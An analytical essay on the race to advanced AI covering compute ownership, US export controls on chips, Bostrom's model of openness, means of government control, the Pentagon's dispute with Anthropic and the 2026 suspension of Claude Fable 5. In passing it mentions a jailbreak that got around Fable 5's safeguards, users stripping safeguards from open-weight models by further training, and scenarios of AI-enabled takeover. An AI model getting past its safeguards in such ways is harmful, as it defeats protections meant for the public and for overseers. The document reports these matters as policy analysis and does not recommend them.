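# Who would lead a race to advanced AI, and what open release of the winning design would change

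## The actors, the race and the meaning of release

The race to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the competition among companies and governments to be the first to build systems that can do most of the intellectual work people now do. Much of the writing about it discusses what the first to succeed could do before anyone else caught up. A related debate is about open release, which means publishing a design so that the power and wealth it brings do not stay in a few hands. Open release would affect the race because a design that anyone can copy changes who can compete.

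### What winning could mean

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A system could be transformative without being superintelligent, for example if it matched an ordinary engineer but ran in millions of cheap copies. Companies and journalists more often speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, TIME magazine described AGI as a system that can do almost any task better, cheaper and faster than a person. AGI in that sense would very likely be transformative once firms and armies used it.

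The frontier, the set of the most capable AI systems at a given time, has probably not reached the transformative level yet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. One institute is a narrow sample of the economy, but its work is desk-based, and one would expect AI to do relatively well at such work.

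Winning the race may mean being the first to build transformative AI, the first to deploy it widely, or the first to gain power that others cannot undo. A different actor could come first in each. The leaders in capability and use already differ by some measures. American companies make the highest-scoring models, yet Chinese laboratories accounted for 73% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, in the latest week tracked as of 3 December 2026, against 19% for American ones. UA.News, in *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*, took those figures from a CNBC report. Who leads in use depends on which users are counted, as the same CNBC report put American models at 81% of the market for app downloads in the third quarter of 2026.

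The meaning with the highest stakes is power that others cannot undo. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. According to TIME, officials who spoke of AGI in these terms believed that it would speed up surveillance, military research and cyberattacks, and that the first nation to have it might find a way to take an adversary's nuclear arsenal offline.

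The holder of such an advantage might use it to set up a singleton, which Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) defines as a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be, for example, a dictatorship or a world federation that answers to billions of voters, so Bostrom treats the rise of a singleton and the capture of the future by a small group as separate possibilities.

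All of this assumes that the winner can control the system it has built. Without that control, finishing first would gain a country very little. Bostrom defines the control problem as how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. He distinguishes it from the political problem of how to get the people and institutions that AI empowers to use it for the common good. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, had both problems in mind when he told TIME that the point of winning was to make AI "work for us rather than against us".

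### Four kinds of actor

The political problem depends on who wins. An actor is accountable if others can inspect, contest and reverse its decisions and remove its leaders. Actors fall roughly into four kinds by this standard.

The United States and China are the standard examples of an accountable and an unaccountable government. American voters can remove their leaders and courts can overturn government decisions, while the Chinese Communist Party rules without competitive national elections. Both labels are a matter of degree, and an American president does not answer to voters in other countries. A company such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has to satisfy investors, customers and regulators, but the public cannot vote its executives out.

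A small group is the unusual case because no example exists at the frontier. Bostrom had in mind a "guy in a garage" who supplies the last missing idea. Today it is easier to imagine a few executives or officials who control a system that thousands of people built and use it for their own ends.

A company that a government orders to build a system and hand it over is, for most purposes, an arm of that government, so the government's accountability is what matters. A company under one founder's complete control may be closer to a small group. Governments can also shape the race without building anything. TIME reported that the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, asked American companies to spread open versions of their systems so that the world would not come to rely on Chinese ones. In 2026 the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on how data centres rent out computing capacity.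 Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cited a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had delayed releases for lack of advanced chips. To judge whether a company or a government will win, it therefore helps to ask who could order the system's use and who could overrule that order.

### Leads, windows and designs

A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. The response window is the time from when the leader gains a capability until others can match it, block it or defend against it. Any one of these closes the window, so it can be much shorter than the lead. Suppose a leader has a system that breaks into computers, the nearest rival needs nine months to build its equal, and software firms need two months to repair the flaws it exploits. The lead is nine months and the response window is two. But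 if the leader spends those two months crippling the rival's project, the rival may never catch up.

To catch up, a follower needs both hardware and knowledge. Compute is the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run AI. During training, a program adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the weights, until the system performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the system. The design is the knowledge needed to reproduce or run the system: the algorithms, the code, the training recipe, the data and the weights. It does not include compute, so a published design is of little use to someone without access to chips.

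### Levels of release

Openness, in Bostrom's description, has many dimensions, and a developer can be more or less open on each. It may publish its safety methods or its goals, for example, while it keeps its algorithms secret. For the parts of the design itself, the practical differences are these:

| What the developer offers | What an outsider can do | What the outsider still lacks |
|---|---|---|
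| Hosted access | Send requests and read the answers | The system itself |
| Papers and ideas | Try to rebuild the method | Working code, exact settings, weights, usually data |
| Code | Run or adapt the program | Weights, usually data, compute for training |
| Weights (open-weight release) | Run the trained system and train it further | Usually the data and the recipe |
| Code, weights and enough of the recipe and data (open-source release) | Rebuild the system and work on a successor | Compute and skilled staff |

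Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, argued that papers and data are safer to share than code, because outsiders struggle to reconstruct the code from them. Even with the paper, other researchers can fail to reproduce a neural network's results, which depend heavily on precise settings and on the machines used. Releasing the weights removes that difficulty, because they are the result of training and anyone who downloads them doesn't need to repeat it.

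Most of the large models of late 2026 are available only through hosted access. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, none of which users can download. Companies also divide hosted access by customer. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the public, and sells the same underlying model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology as Claude Mythos 5.2, mainly to organisations that pass its checks. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A defender-first window is the period when selected defenders can use a model before the public can. Baidu published the weights of a lower-cost model in the same week, and Amazon followed with its first open-weight model by early December.

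A developer that hosts its model can refuse a customer, add a safeguard overnight, or withdraw the model altogether. Anthropic, for example, has promised only that it will not retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027. Once a developer releases the weights and strangers copy them, the copies run without contacting the developer, which cannot shut them down or find them all. A licence can forbid certain uses, but it stops only those who obey it or whom a court can reach. Releasing a corrected version does not change the old copies, and users can weaken the model's safeguards by training it further. Krakovna saw the same danger in releasing all the code needed to run an AGI, because anyone with enough computing power could start it, and nobody could easily shut it down or stop it from copying itself across the internet.

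The loss of control matters because downloadable models already have dangerous capabilities. In a controlled test at Epoch AI, Zhipu's open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human input (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Rivals can still learn part of a design when its developer withholds the weights. One way is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Many observers believe that Chinese laboratories have gained a good deal this way, though Tom's Hardware noted that several of those laboratories deny it. Rivals may also build a substitute, another system with about the same capability, in which case publication changes less.

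### How the steps connect

Most arguments about the race follow the same reasoning. Compute, money, data and skilled people determine who leads, and the lead determines what the leader can do before others respond. Releasing the design then changes who can compete and who gains from the result.

Each step is open to dispute. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to some of OpenAI's best, at what it said was a far lower cost. The release shook the belief in Washington that the American lead was comfortable, and it is evidence against a simple rule that the richest project wins. Resources remain very unequal, however. Bogaart and colleagues put the American share of AI compute installed since 2022 at 72%, and China's at about 10%.

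Bostrom concluded that openness could strengthen or weaken existing powers, depending on whether hardware or ideas turn out to be the bottleneck. If every developer has the same algorithms, he reasoned, the remaining differences come mainly from compute and data, so openness favours those who already have money and hardware. But openness also helps small teams, because they no longer have to make every discovery themselves. Under complete secrecy, a group's chance of winning should rise faster than its size. If it rose with the square of the size, for example, a group ten times as large would have a hundred times the chance. If everyone shares their work and the winner is whoever adds one last idea, the larger group's advantage falls to roughly ten times. Bostrom's argument concerns openness throughout development. A leader that published its design only after winning might already have used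 its lead.

### From 2014 to the present frontier

People worried about a race to advanced AI before the companies now in it existed. The author Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that laws against the technology would merely ensure that someone else got it first. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later examined whether one project could get far enough ahead of the rest to decide the future alone.

When OpenAI was founded in December 2015, co-founder Elon Musk said that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no person or small group would hold an AI superpower. Critics replied that the same openness would put a dangerous system in the hands of anyone who could run it, and would leave a careful developer less time to make it safe. In 2016, Krakovna thought complete secrecy and complete openness both looked very bad, and proposed deciding separately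 whether to release each part of a system. For instance, a developer might publish the code that states what a system is trying to achieve and withhold the code that makes it good at achieving it. The proposal fits present models less well, because training spreads whatever aims they have through the weights, where people cannot simply read them. OpenAI now keeps the weights of its flagship models closed.

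Which company leads in late 2026 depends somewhat on the measure, but the same few American companies rank near the top each time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, with 65 points. In November, Artificial Analysis placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of professional tasks (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). Google led in the anonymous user votes reported by 凤凰网 (*AI大模型周榜*, 2026), with Meta's Muse Wonder fourth and Fable 5.2 seventh, though such votes record what users like and are a poor guide to what a model can do. In early December, the newsletter writer thezvi still called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model (*AI #197*).

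The strongest Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek, are some way behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-ranked Chinese model on the Intelligence Index, scored 47 points in late November, after a change in method that had slightly lowered Chinese models' relative standing. Open-weight models also trail closed ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the best open-weight models scored about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier.

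## Who controls the resources that decide the race

The companies that top the rankings in late 2026 are also among the heaviest users of compute, but not in exactly the same order. Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index, had about a third less computing power than OpenAI at the end of 2025. Chinese developers have much less than either, and they trail by months rather than years. More chips evidently help, but better ideas can partly make up for a shortage. How far they can do so affects whether a government, a large company or a small group has the best chance of winning.

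### How the resources combine

A developer can improve its models by training them on more compute, or by finding algorithms that get more out of each chip. These gains multiply, so a company with 100,000 chips can in principle match a rival with 300,000 if its training method is three times as efficient. Data limits what a model can learn from this compute, and electricity limits how many chips can run. A developer also needs skilled people to find better algorithms, and money to pay for the people and the hardware.

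The search for algorithms also uses compute, because researchers test their ideas by training many trial models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which investment pays for better computers, which produce more capable systems, which attract users and further investment. The compute behind notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so a developer that only keeps its current chips soon falls behind.

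The resources differ in how easily they change hands:

| Resource | Can a newcomer buy it? | Can a holder hoard it? | Can a government seize or block it? | Can a rival copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes, or rent it, if suppliers agree | Yes | Yes, because large data centres are hard to hide | No |
| Money | Investors may provide it | Yes | Yes, through taxes and sanctions | No |
| Electricity | Yes, where the grid has spare capacity | Partly, through long contracts | Yes, through permits and rationing | No |
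| Skilled people | Yes, with high pay | Only until they leave | Partly; it can stop them from leaving but cannot order good ideas | No |
| Data | Some of it | Yes | Yes | Yes, once a rival gets access |
| Algorithms | Mainly by hiring people who know them | Only while the secret holds | Partly, through secrecy orders | Yes, at very little cost |

Algorithms are hard to hoard partly because, as Bostrom noted, ideas spread when staff and interns move between laboratories. He also thought that talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish, since publication builds their reputation, so a company that insists on secrecy may find it harder to hire them.

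### Who holds the compute

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that could do as many simple operations per second. The conversion is rough because a chip's usefulness also depends on its memory, connections and software.

Five American companies owned 71% of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's estimates from chip sales and company disclosures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Google first at the end of 2025, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the total. Most of that comes from chips Google designs itself. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million, according to a summary of the same estimates on longform.social.

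Owners and users are often different companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (90% interval) | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Its parent company |
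| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Rented from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Its parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | Mostly its own |

The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million, less than a third of the roughly 20 million in the world. Much of the rest runs advertising systems and other products, or is rented to customers. The leading developers could therefore expand by outbidding other users, and in principle so could a newcomer.

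OpenAI and Anthropic depend on companies that have their own AI projects. Google, for example, supplies Anthropic with chips and competes with it for customers. Both companies profit from this today, but a supplier that thought transformative AI was close might prefer to keep its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want to invest in their own hardware, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026.

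Governments own little of this hardware. Pilz and colleagues catalogued about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Companies' share of the total performance rose from under 40% to about 80% over that period, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The catalogue covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, but governments tend to publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true shift may be larger. Public bodies can also rent time on private machines, so they may have access to more computing power than they own.

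Estimates of China's share vary more because they count different things. Pilz and colleagues estimated that about 15% of computing performance was located in China in March 2025, compared with about 75% in the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and chips they rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* included both and estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, which would be 9% to 24% of a world total of 20 million. Even the top of that range is less than Google alone owns, and many Chinese companies share it.

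### Money, electricity and people

Companies have gained this position mainly by outspending everyone else. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the hardware in xAI's Colossus, the world's leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, cost $7 billion. The two most expensive government systems, Frontier and El Capitan in the United States, cost about $600 million each. OpenAI alone has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than eighty times the cost of either government system. Capital spending on AI across the industry is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

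France, Britain, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have begun to fund their own AI computing, but Pilz and colleagues found that most of these projects are small compared with the leading American ones. At least for the largest states, the gap is due more to priorities than to a lack of money. The US government spends several trillion dollars a year and could match any company's spending on AI if Congress chose to, but it would then have to wait for chips and power or take them from the companies that already have them.

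Chinese developers also have much less revenue to reinvest. In *How do Chinese AI companies make money?*, listed under Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Wu and Ho estimated that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. State support could fill some of that gap, but money is of limited use to a company if no one is allowed to sell it chips.

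Electricity may soon limit the rich developers more than money does. The world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). OpenAI's load grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Pilz and colleagues project that if the trends up to 2025 continue, a single leading supercomputer will need 9 gigawatts by 2030, the output of about nine nuclear reactors. They expect power to become the main constraint. Developers can partly avoid this constraint by spreading one training run over several sites, as Google and OpenAI reportedly have. Countries that approve power plants quickly and companies that secure power connections early would still have an advantage.

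Talent is harder to count than chips, so the best available proxy is who builds the models. American companies had a part in 338 of the 476 notable AI models in the Epoch AI records that Pilz and colleagues used, and they trained 18 of the 25 largest. Universities' share of large machine learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. These counts are weak evidence of where the best individual researchers are, since a model's owner gets the credit for work that a few dozen people may have done. But they show where researchers have to go to work on the largest systems.

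### How American controls limit Chinese developers

American companies design most of the leading AI chips. Chinese factories have struggled to make equivalents, largely because China cannot build or freely import the machines that print the finest circuits. Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to an Epoch AI estimate updated in September. Its next chip, the Ascend 950DT, has half the memory of Nvidia's Rubin and moves data in and out of it about a fifth as fast, according to a Tom's Hardware comparison.

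The United States has used this advantage to restrict sales, and since 2022 sellers have needed a licence to ship H100 chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the Commerce Department's export rules, has since changed course more than once. In January 2026 it eased the policy for the newer H200 and similar chips, allowing officials to judge each application on its merits (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The text in the Federal Register caps total shipments of each such chip to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to American customers. In May the bureau reminded sellers that they also need licences to ship to Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad (Tolomia, Quartz, 2026).

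A Chinese developer could still train its model on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Indonesia. BIS issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. Linked data centres count together, so a customer cannot stay under the limit by splitting its work between them. The rule also covers access through an intermediary and chips already in place if their use changes.

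The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to the Reuters report *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* in The Business Times. OpenAI used more than two thousand times that amount at the end of 2025. A university group or a small firm could still rent enough for modest experiments, but nobody could train a frontier model within the limit. BIS also presumes that a supplier knew of a forbidden use if a data centre will not say who its customers are, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence as well, with an exemption for companies based in the United States.

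Chinese developers differ in how exposed they are to the rental rule. Moonshot rents most of its training compute and prefers foreign providers. One person familiar with the company told Reuters that the usual six months between its major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost all overseas access, and that its next flagship model might slip to mid-2027. Moonshot has looked for capacity in Europe, and reportedly gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to train on Chinese chips, which should protect them somewhat from the rule, though Zhipu is also behind schedule.

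These reports rest on a few anonymous sources, and the chip rules are only one of the causes they give. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 had already fallen behind partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that blocking distillation slows smaller updates soon, while the loss of rented compute hurts the large training runs behind the next flagship models. Some data centre operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission for services they already provide, so the full effect has yet to appear.

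Chan also expects that Chinese developers who switch to domestic chips now because of the rule will fall behind the Americans for a time, but will be less vulnerable to foreign restrictions once those chips are good enough. Paul Triolo, of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, called 2027 a critical year for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. The controls have probably given the United States more time but reduced its future leverage, and the size of both effects depends on how fast Chinese factories improve.

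### What sharing does to the balance between large and small

The controls apply to hardware, so they matter only to the extent that hardware decides the race. How much it does is uncertain, and Bostrom based his argument about openness and existing powers on the same uncertainty.

If algorithms are shared and compute decides the race, influence over AI would roughly follow existing wealth and power, since money can buy compute and governments can partly control it. An algorithmic breakthrough made in secret is much less predictable and could come from any company or group. Bostrom thought a small group was more likely to make a critical discovery than to get hold of most of the world's computing power. Someone who trusts existing governments and the wider public more than whichever laboratory happens to make the breakthrough might therefore want algorithms to be open.

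When ideas are the bottleneck, openness instead helps small groups. Bostrom illustrated why with a model he called too simple to be realistic. In the model, each researcher finds any given key idea at a rate *r* per year, and an AI needs *k* such ideas. A lone researcher who works for *y* years finds a particular idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and finds all *k* with probability *p*^*k*. In a group of *n* researchers who share everything among themselves, the probability of finding each idea rises to *q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*). The group is then (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the lone researcher to succeed.

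Suppose a lone researcher has about a 1% chance of finding each missing idea in the time available. A group of ten then has about a 9.6% chance. If only one idea is missing, the group is about 9.6 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher, almost in proportion to its size. If two are missing, it is about 91 times as likely, and if three are missing, about 875 times. Publishing all but one of the ideas brings the ratio back down to about 9.6.

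A larger group's advantage shrinks when ideas are easy to find. If a lone researcher had a 63% chance of finding each idea, a group of ten would be only about 2.5 times as likely to find two. Secrecy therefore hurts small groups most when many hard problems remain.

The same reasoning applies to a race among several groups. Suppose one laboratory employs 100 researchers, ten others employ 10 each, and exactly one of the eleven wins. If each laboratory's chance of winning is proportional to its size, the large laboratory wins with probability 100 / (100 + 10 × 10), or 50%. If it is proportional to the square of its size, the large laboratory wins with probability 10,000 / (10,000 + 10 × 100), or about 91%, and each small laboratory's chance falls from 5% to 0.9%. The exponent of 2 is only illustrative. With an exponent of 3, the large laboratory would win 99% of the time.

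The example leaves out hardware, which can reverse the result. Suppose all the laboratories share their ideas, so that each one's chance of winning is proportional to its size, but the large one has ten times as much compute per researcher, which raises its weight tenfold. Its weight is then 1,000, against 100 for the ten small laboratories combined, and it again wins 91% of the time. Its extra compute gives it an advantage equal to the one its large staff provided before ideas were shared.

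### Hardware or insight

Chinese developers provide the best evidence of how much ideas matter. Zhipu claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), match models with 2 to 3 trillion. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to changes in its architecture. These are the developers' own claims, and a smaller model does not necessarily take proportionately less compute to train. If Zhipu's figure did carry over to training, the gain would be roughly three- to fourfold. That is about as large as the difference in compute between SpaceXAI and OpenAI at the end of 2025, so an algorithmic advance can plausibly help as much as a very large investment in chips.

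OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of the last two years. A rival that found a fourfold efficiency improvement and kept it secret would gain roughly what OpenAI gained in twelve months by buying and renting more chips. If the improvement leaked, OpenAI would have both the improvement and the extra chips. Some of the apparent efficiency of Chinese models may also come from distillation, or training on the outputs of another company's model, in which case that company's compute contributed to the result.

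Finding ideas also takes hardware. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and the other half to serving users. In 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI noted the same pattern at other laboratories. If the same was true in 2025, OpenAI's experiments used more than 430,000 H100-equivalents, over twice the number of chips in Colossus. Experiments probably need a lot of hardware because a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one, and only those with large machines can find out in advance.

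Heavy use of compute does not prove that developers need it. A company with spare chips will run experiments that one with fewer would skip, and some ideas require little more than thought. The rental rule is a cleaner test because it takes compute away from developers but leaves them their researchers and methods. Moonshot reportedly expects its progress to slow by half or more if it loses access to overseas compute, and does not think capacity in China could make up the shortfall. If Moonshot keeps its old pace on fewer chips, that would be good evidence that insight is important.

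For now, compute looks like the tighter constraint at the frontier, and ideas largely determine the ranking among those who have enough of it. By Bostrom's reasoning, sharing algorithms would then favour existing powers, but only a few of them. In 2017 he described computing power as fairly widely distributed, even internationally. Five American companies now own most of it, and the US government influences who else may buy or rent the rest. If influence followed compute, it would be much more concentrated in these few organisations than if it followed wealth or population.

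### How likely a small group is to win

An independent group would start far behind. Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip, and at that price a group with $100 million could buy fewer than 3,000 chips. OpenAI used about 300 times as many for research and training alone at the end of 2025. The group could rent chips for a short period instead, but it would still need many trial runs before a final one.

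A small group's best hope is a hardware overhang, Bostrom's term for a world that already has far more computing power than the right algorithm would need. If the group found a training method a hundred times as efficient as today's, 3,000 chips would do the work of 300,000. It could get most of the other ideas from open models and published papers, and the chips from cloud companies. The potential overhang grows every year as the world adds hardware.

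A small group could win the race, but it would have to find the method without large experiments, keep it secret from companies with many more people looking for the same thing, and turn it into a working system before anyone noticed. If it sought investment or a large cloud contract, it would have to show investors or suppliers some of its work. Most groups in that position would probably sell the idea or join a larger company, and so lose their independence. If AI systems come to do much of the research, the number of researchers a project has will depend largely on how many copies it can run, which again favours those with hardware.

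An independent small group looks unlikely to win while progress depends on large experiments. Its main chance is a single very efficient discovery. A medium-sized company is a more realistic outsider, since DeepSeek and Moonshot have stayed within reach of the leaders. A few people inside a leading company are better placed than either, because they could use its chips, staff and power contracts if those with the authority to stop them didn't.

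## Whether governments would take control of the leading project

A government may be the only outsider with the authority to stop a few insiders from misusing a leading company's system, but it may also want the system for itself. Companies make the most capable models and own most of the hardware, so a government that wants to lead has to influence a company, take one over or start its own project. Events in 2026 suggest that the US government can, within hours, stop an American company from selling a model, but has much more trouble making a company supply what officials want.

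### The means available

The means of control run roughly from the mildest to the most forceful:

| Means | What the state gains | How fast it works | What the state still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Use of the system and some influence over its terms | Months to agree, days to cancel | A say over research or other customers |
| Equity stake | A share of the profits, and perhaps votes | Months of negotiation | Control, unless the stake is large and carries votes |
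| Compute and energy deals | Conditions that a developer accepts in return for support | Months or years | Leverage over a developer with other suppliers |
| Licensing and release orders | The power to delay or withdraw a model | Hours, if the law already allows it | The model itself |
| Compulsory contracts | First claim on what a company produces | Weeks, or longer if the company sues | Ownership and willing staff |
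| Nationalisation | The company and its weights | Probably months, because Congress would have to act | Staff who want to leave, and hardware the company only rents |
| State project | Authority over the design from the start | Years | The companies' head start and revenue |

Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation usually begins with milder means, and that by this definition it has already begun. The definition is broad, but control of the leading project would require something close to the power to order a company to hand over its weights, which a small stake in the company doesn't give a government.

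### Purchasing and the dispute with Anthropic

Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. A customer of that size has some influence, but not much, since OpenAI alone has committed to spend 250 times as much on compute in 2026.

Anthropic would not let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person involved. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted contractors to accept "all lawful uses", and his officials said commanders had to be sure a model would perform a lawful task when they needed it. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) recounts from the court record that Claude had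 already refused some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents.

In February 2026 President Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label officials had mostly kept for foreign adversaries. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop working with the company. Defence contractors must now certify that they do not use Claude in their military work.

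The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that one of the designations was unlawful. The law behind it, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defines a supply chain risk mainly as an adversary who might sabotage government systems. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rested on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology, whatever their motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from performing national security work (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the majority had read the word "manipulate"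 too broadly.

The Pentagon won the right to remove Claude but did not get the unrestricted version it had asked for. Anthropic kept both restrictions and is still among the leading developers. The ruling may have more effect on other developers, who now know they can lose defence work by limiting how the military uses their products. Those that earn little from the military have less reason to worry.

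### Stakes, chips and electricity

By July 2026 OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake. Supporters of the idea presented it as a way for citizens to share in AI's profits. Trump administration officials had also held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about buying shares or sharing profits, according to R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies.

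The size of a government's stake matters less than the rights that come with it. Kalash would give the government non-voting shares and keep them in a separate fund, so even a large holding would provide only money. With exactly half of the voting shares, the government could block any decision that needs a majority, but it would need one more vote to pass its own. Officials would learn more about a company's plans from a 1% stake with a board seat than from a 5% stake without one.

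A stake could even weaken a government's other powers over a company. Kalash warns that a government that owns part of a company may become less willing to investigate it or enforce competition law against it. Officials would have a financial reason to let the company grow, and the company could rely on the government's stake for political protection.

Support with chips or electricity works in a similar way. India gives its AI companies access to publicly funded compute, and it may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return. The US government has few chips to offer the leading developers, but it can influence permits for power plants and data centres. Kalash suggests that states ask for something in exchange, such as rights to use a model or a copy of essential infrastructure held in escrow. A third party would hold the copy and hand it over if, for example, the company failed.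 Escrow is one of the few mild measures that could eventually give the government a working system.

A president also has informal influence. In November, thezvi wrote in *AI #196* that Trump had intervened to reinstate Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, after the stock market fell. If that brief account is right, the president helped decide who ran the main supplier of AI chips without the government taking it over.

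### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that invited developers to let the government test their most advanced models for national security risks. The tests could last up to a month before a public release, and Newsday (2026) reported that participation would be voluntary. The details of the scheme were confidential, and in September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish them in a letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

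On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, which it had released commercially earlier that week, and from Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not immediately separate its customers by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

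The Commerce Department therefore caused the suspension, and Anthropic chose to comply by shutting the models down worldwide. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department's role, and calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Export law can apply within the United States because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export.

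Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account, and the government has not published its evidence. The department lifted the controls at the end of June, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access would begin to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

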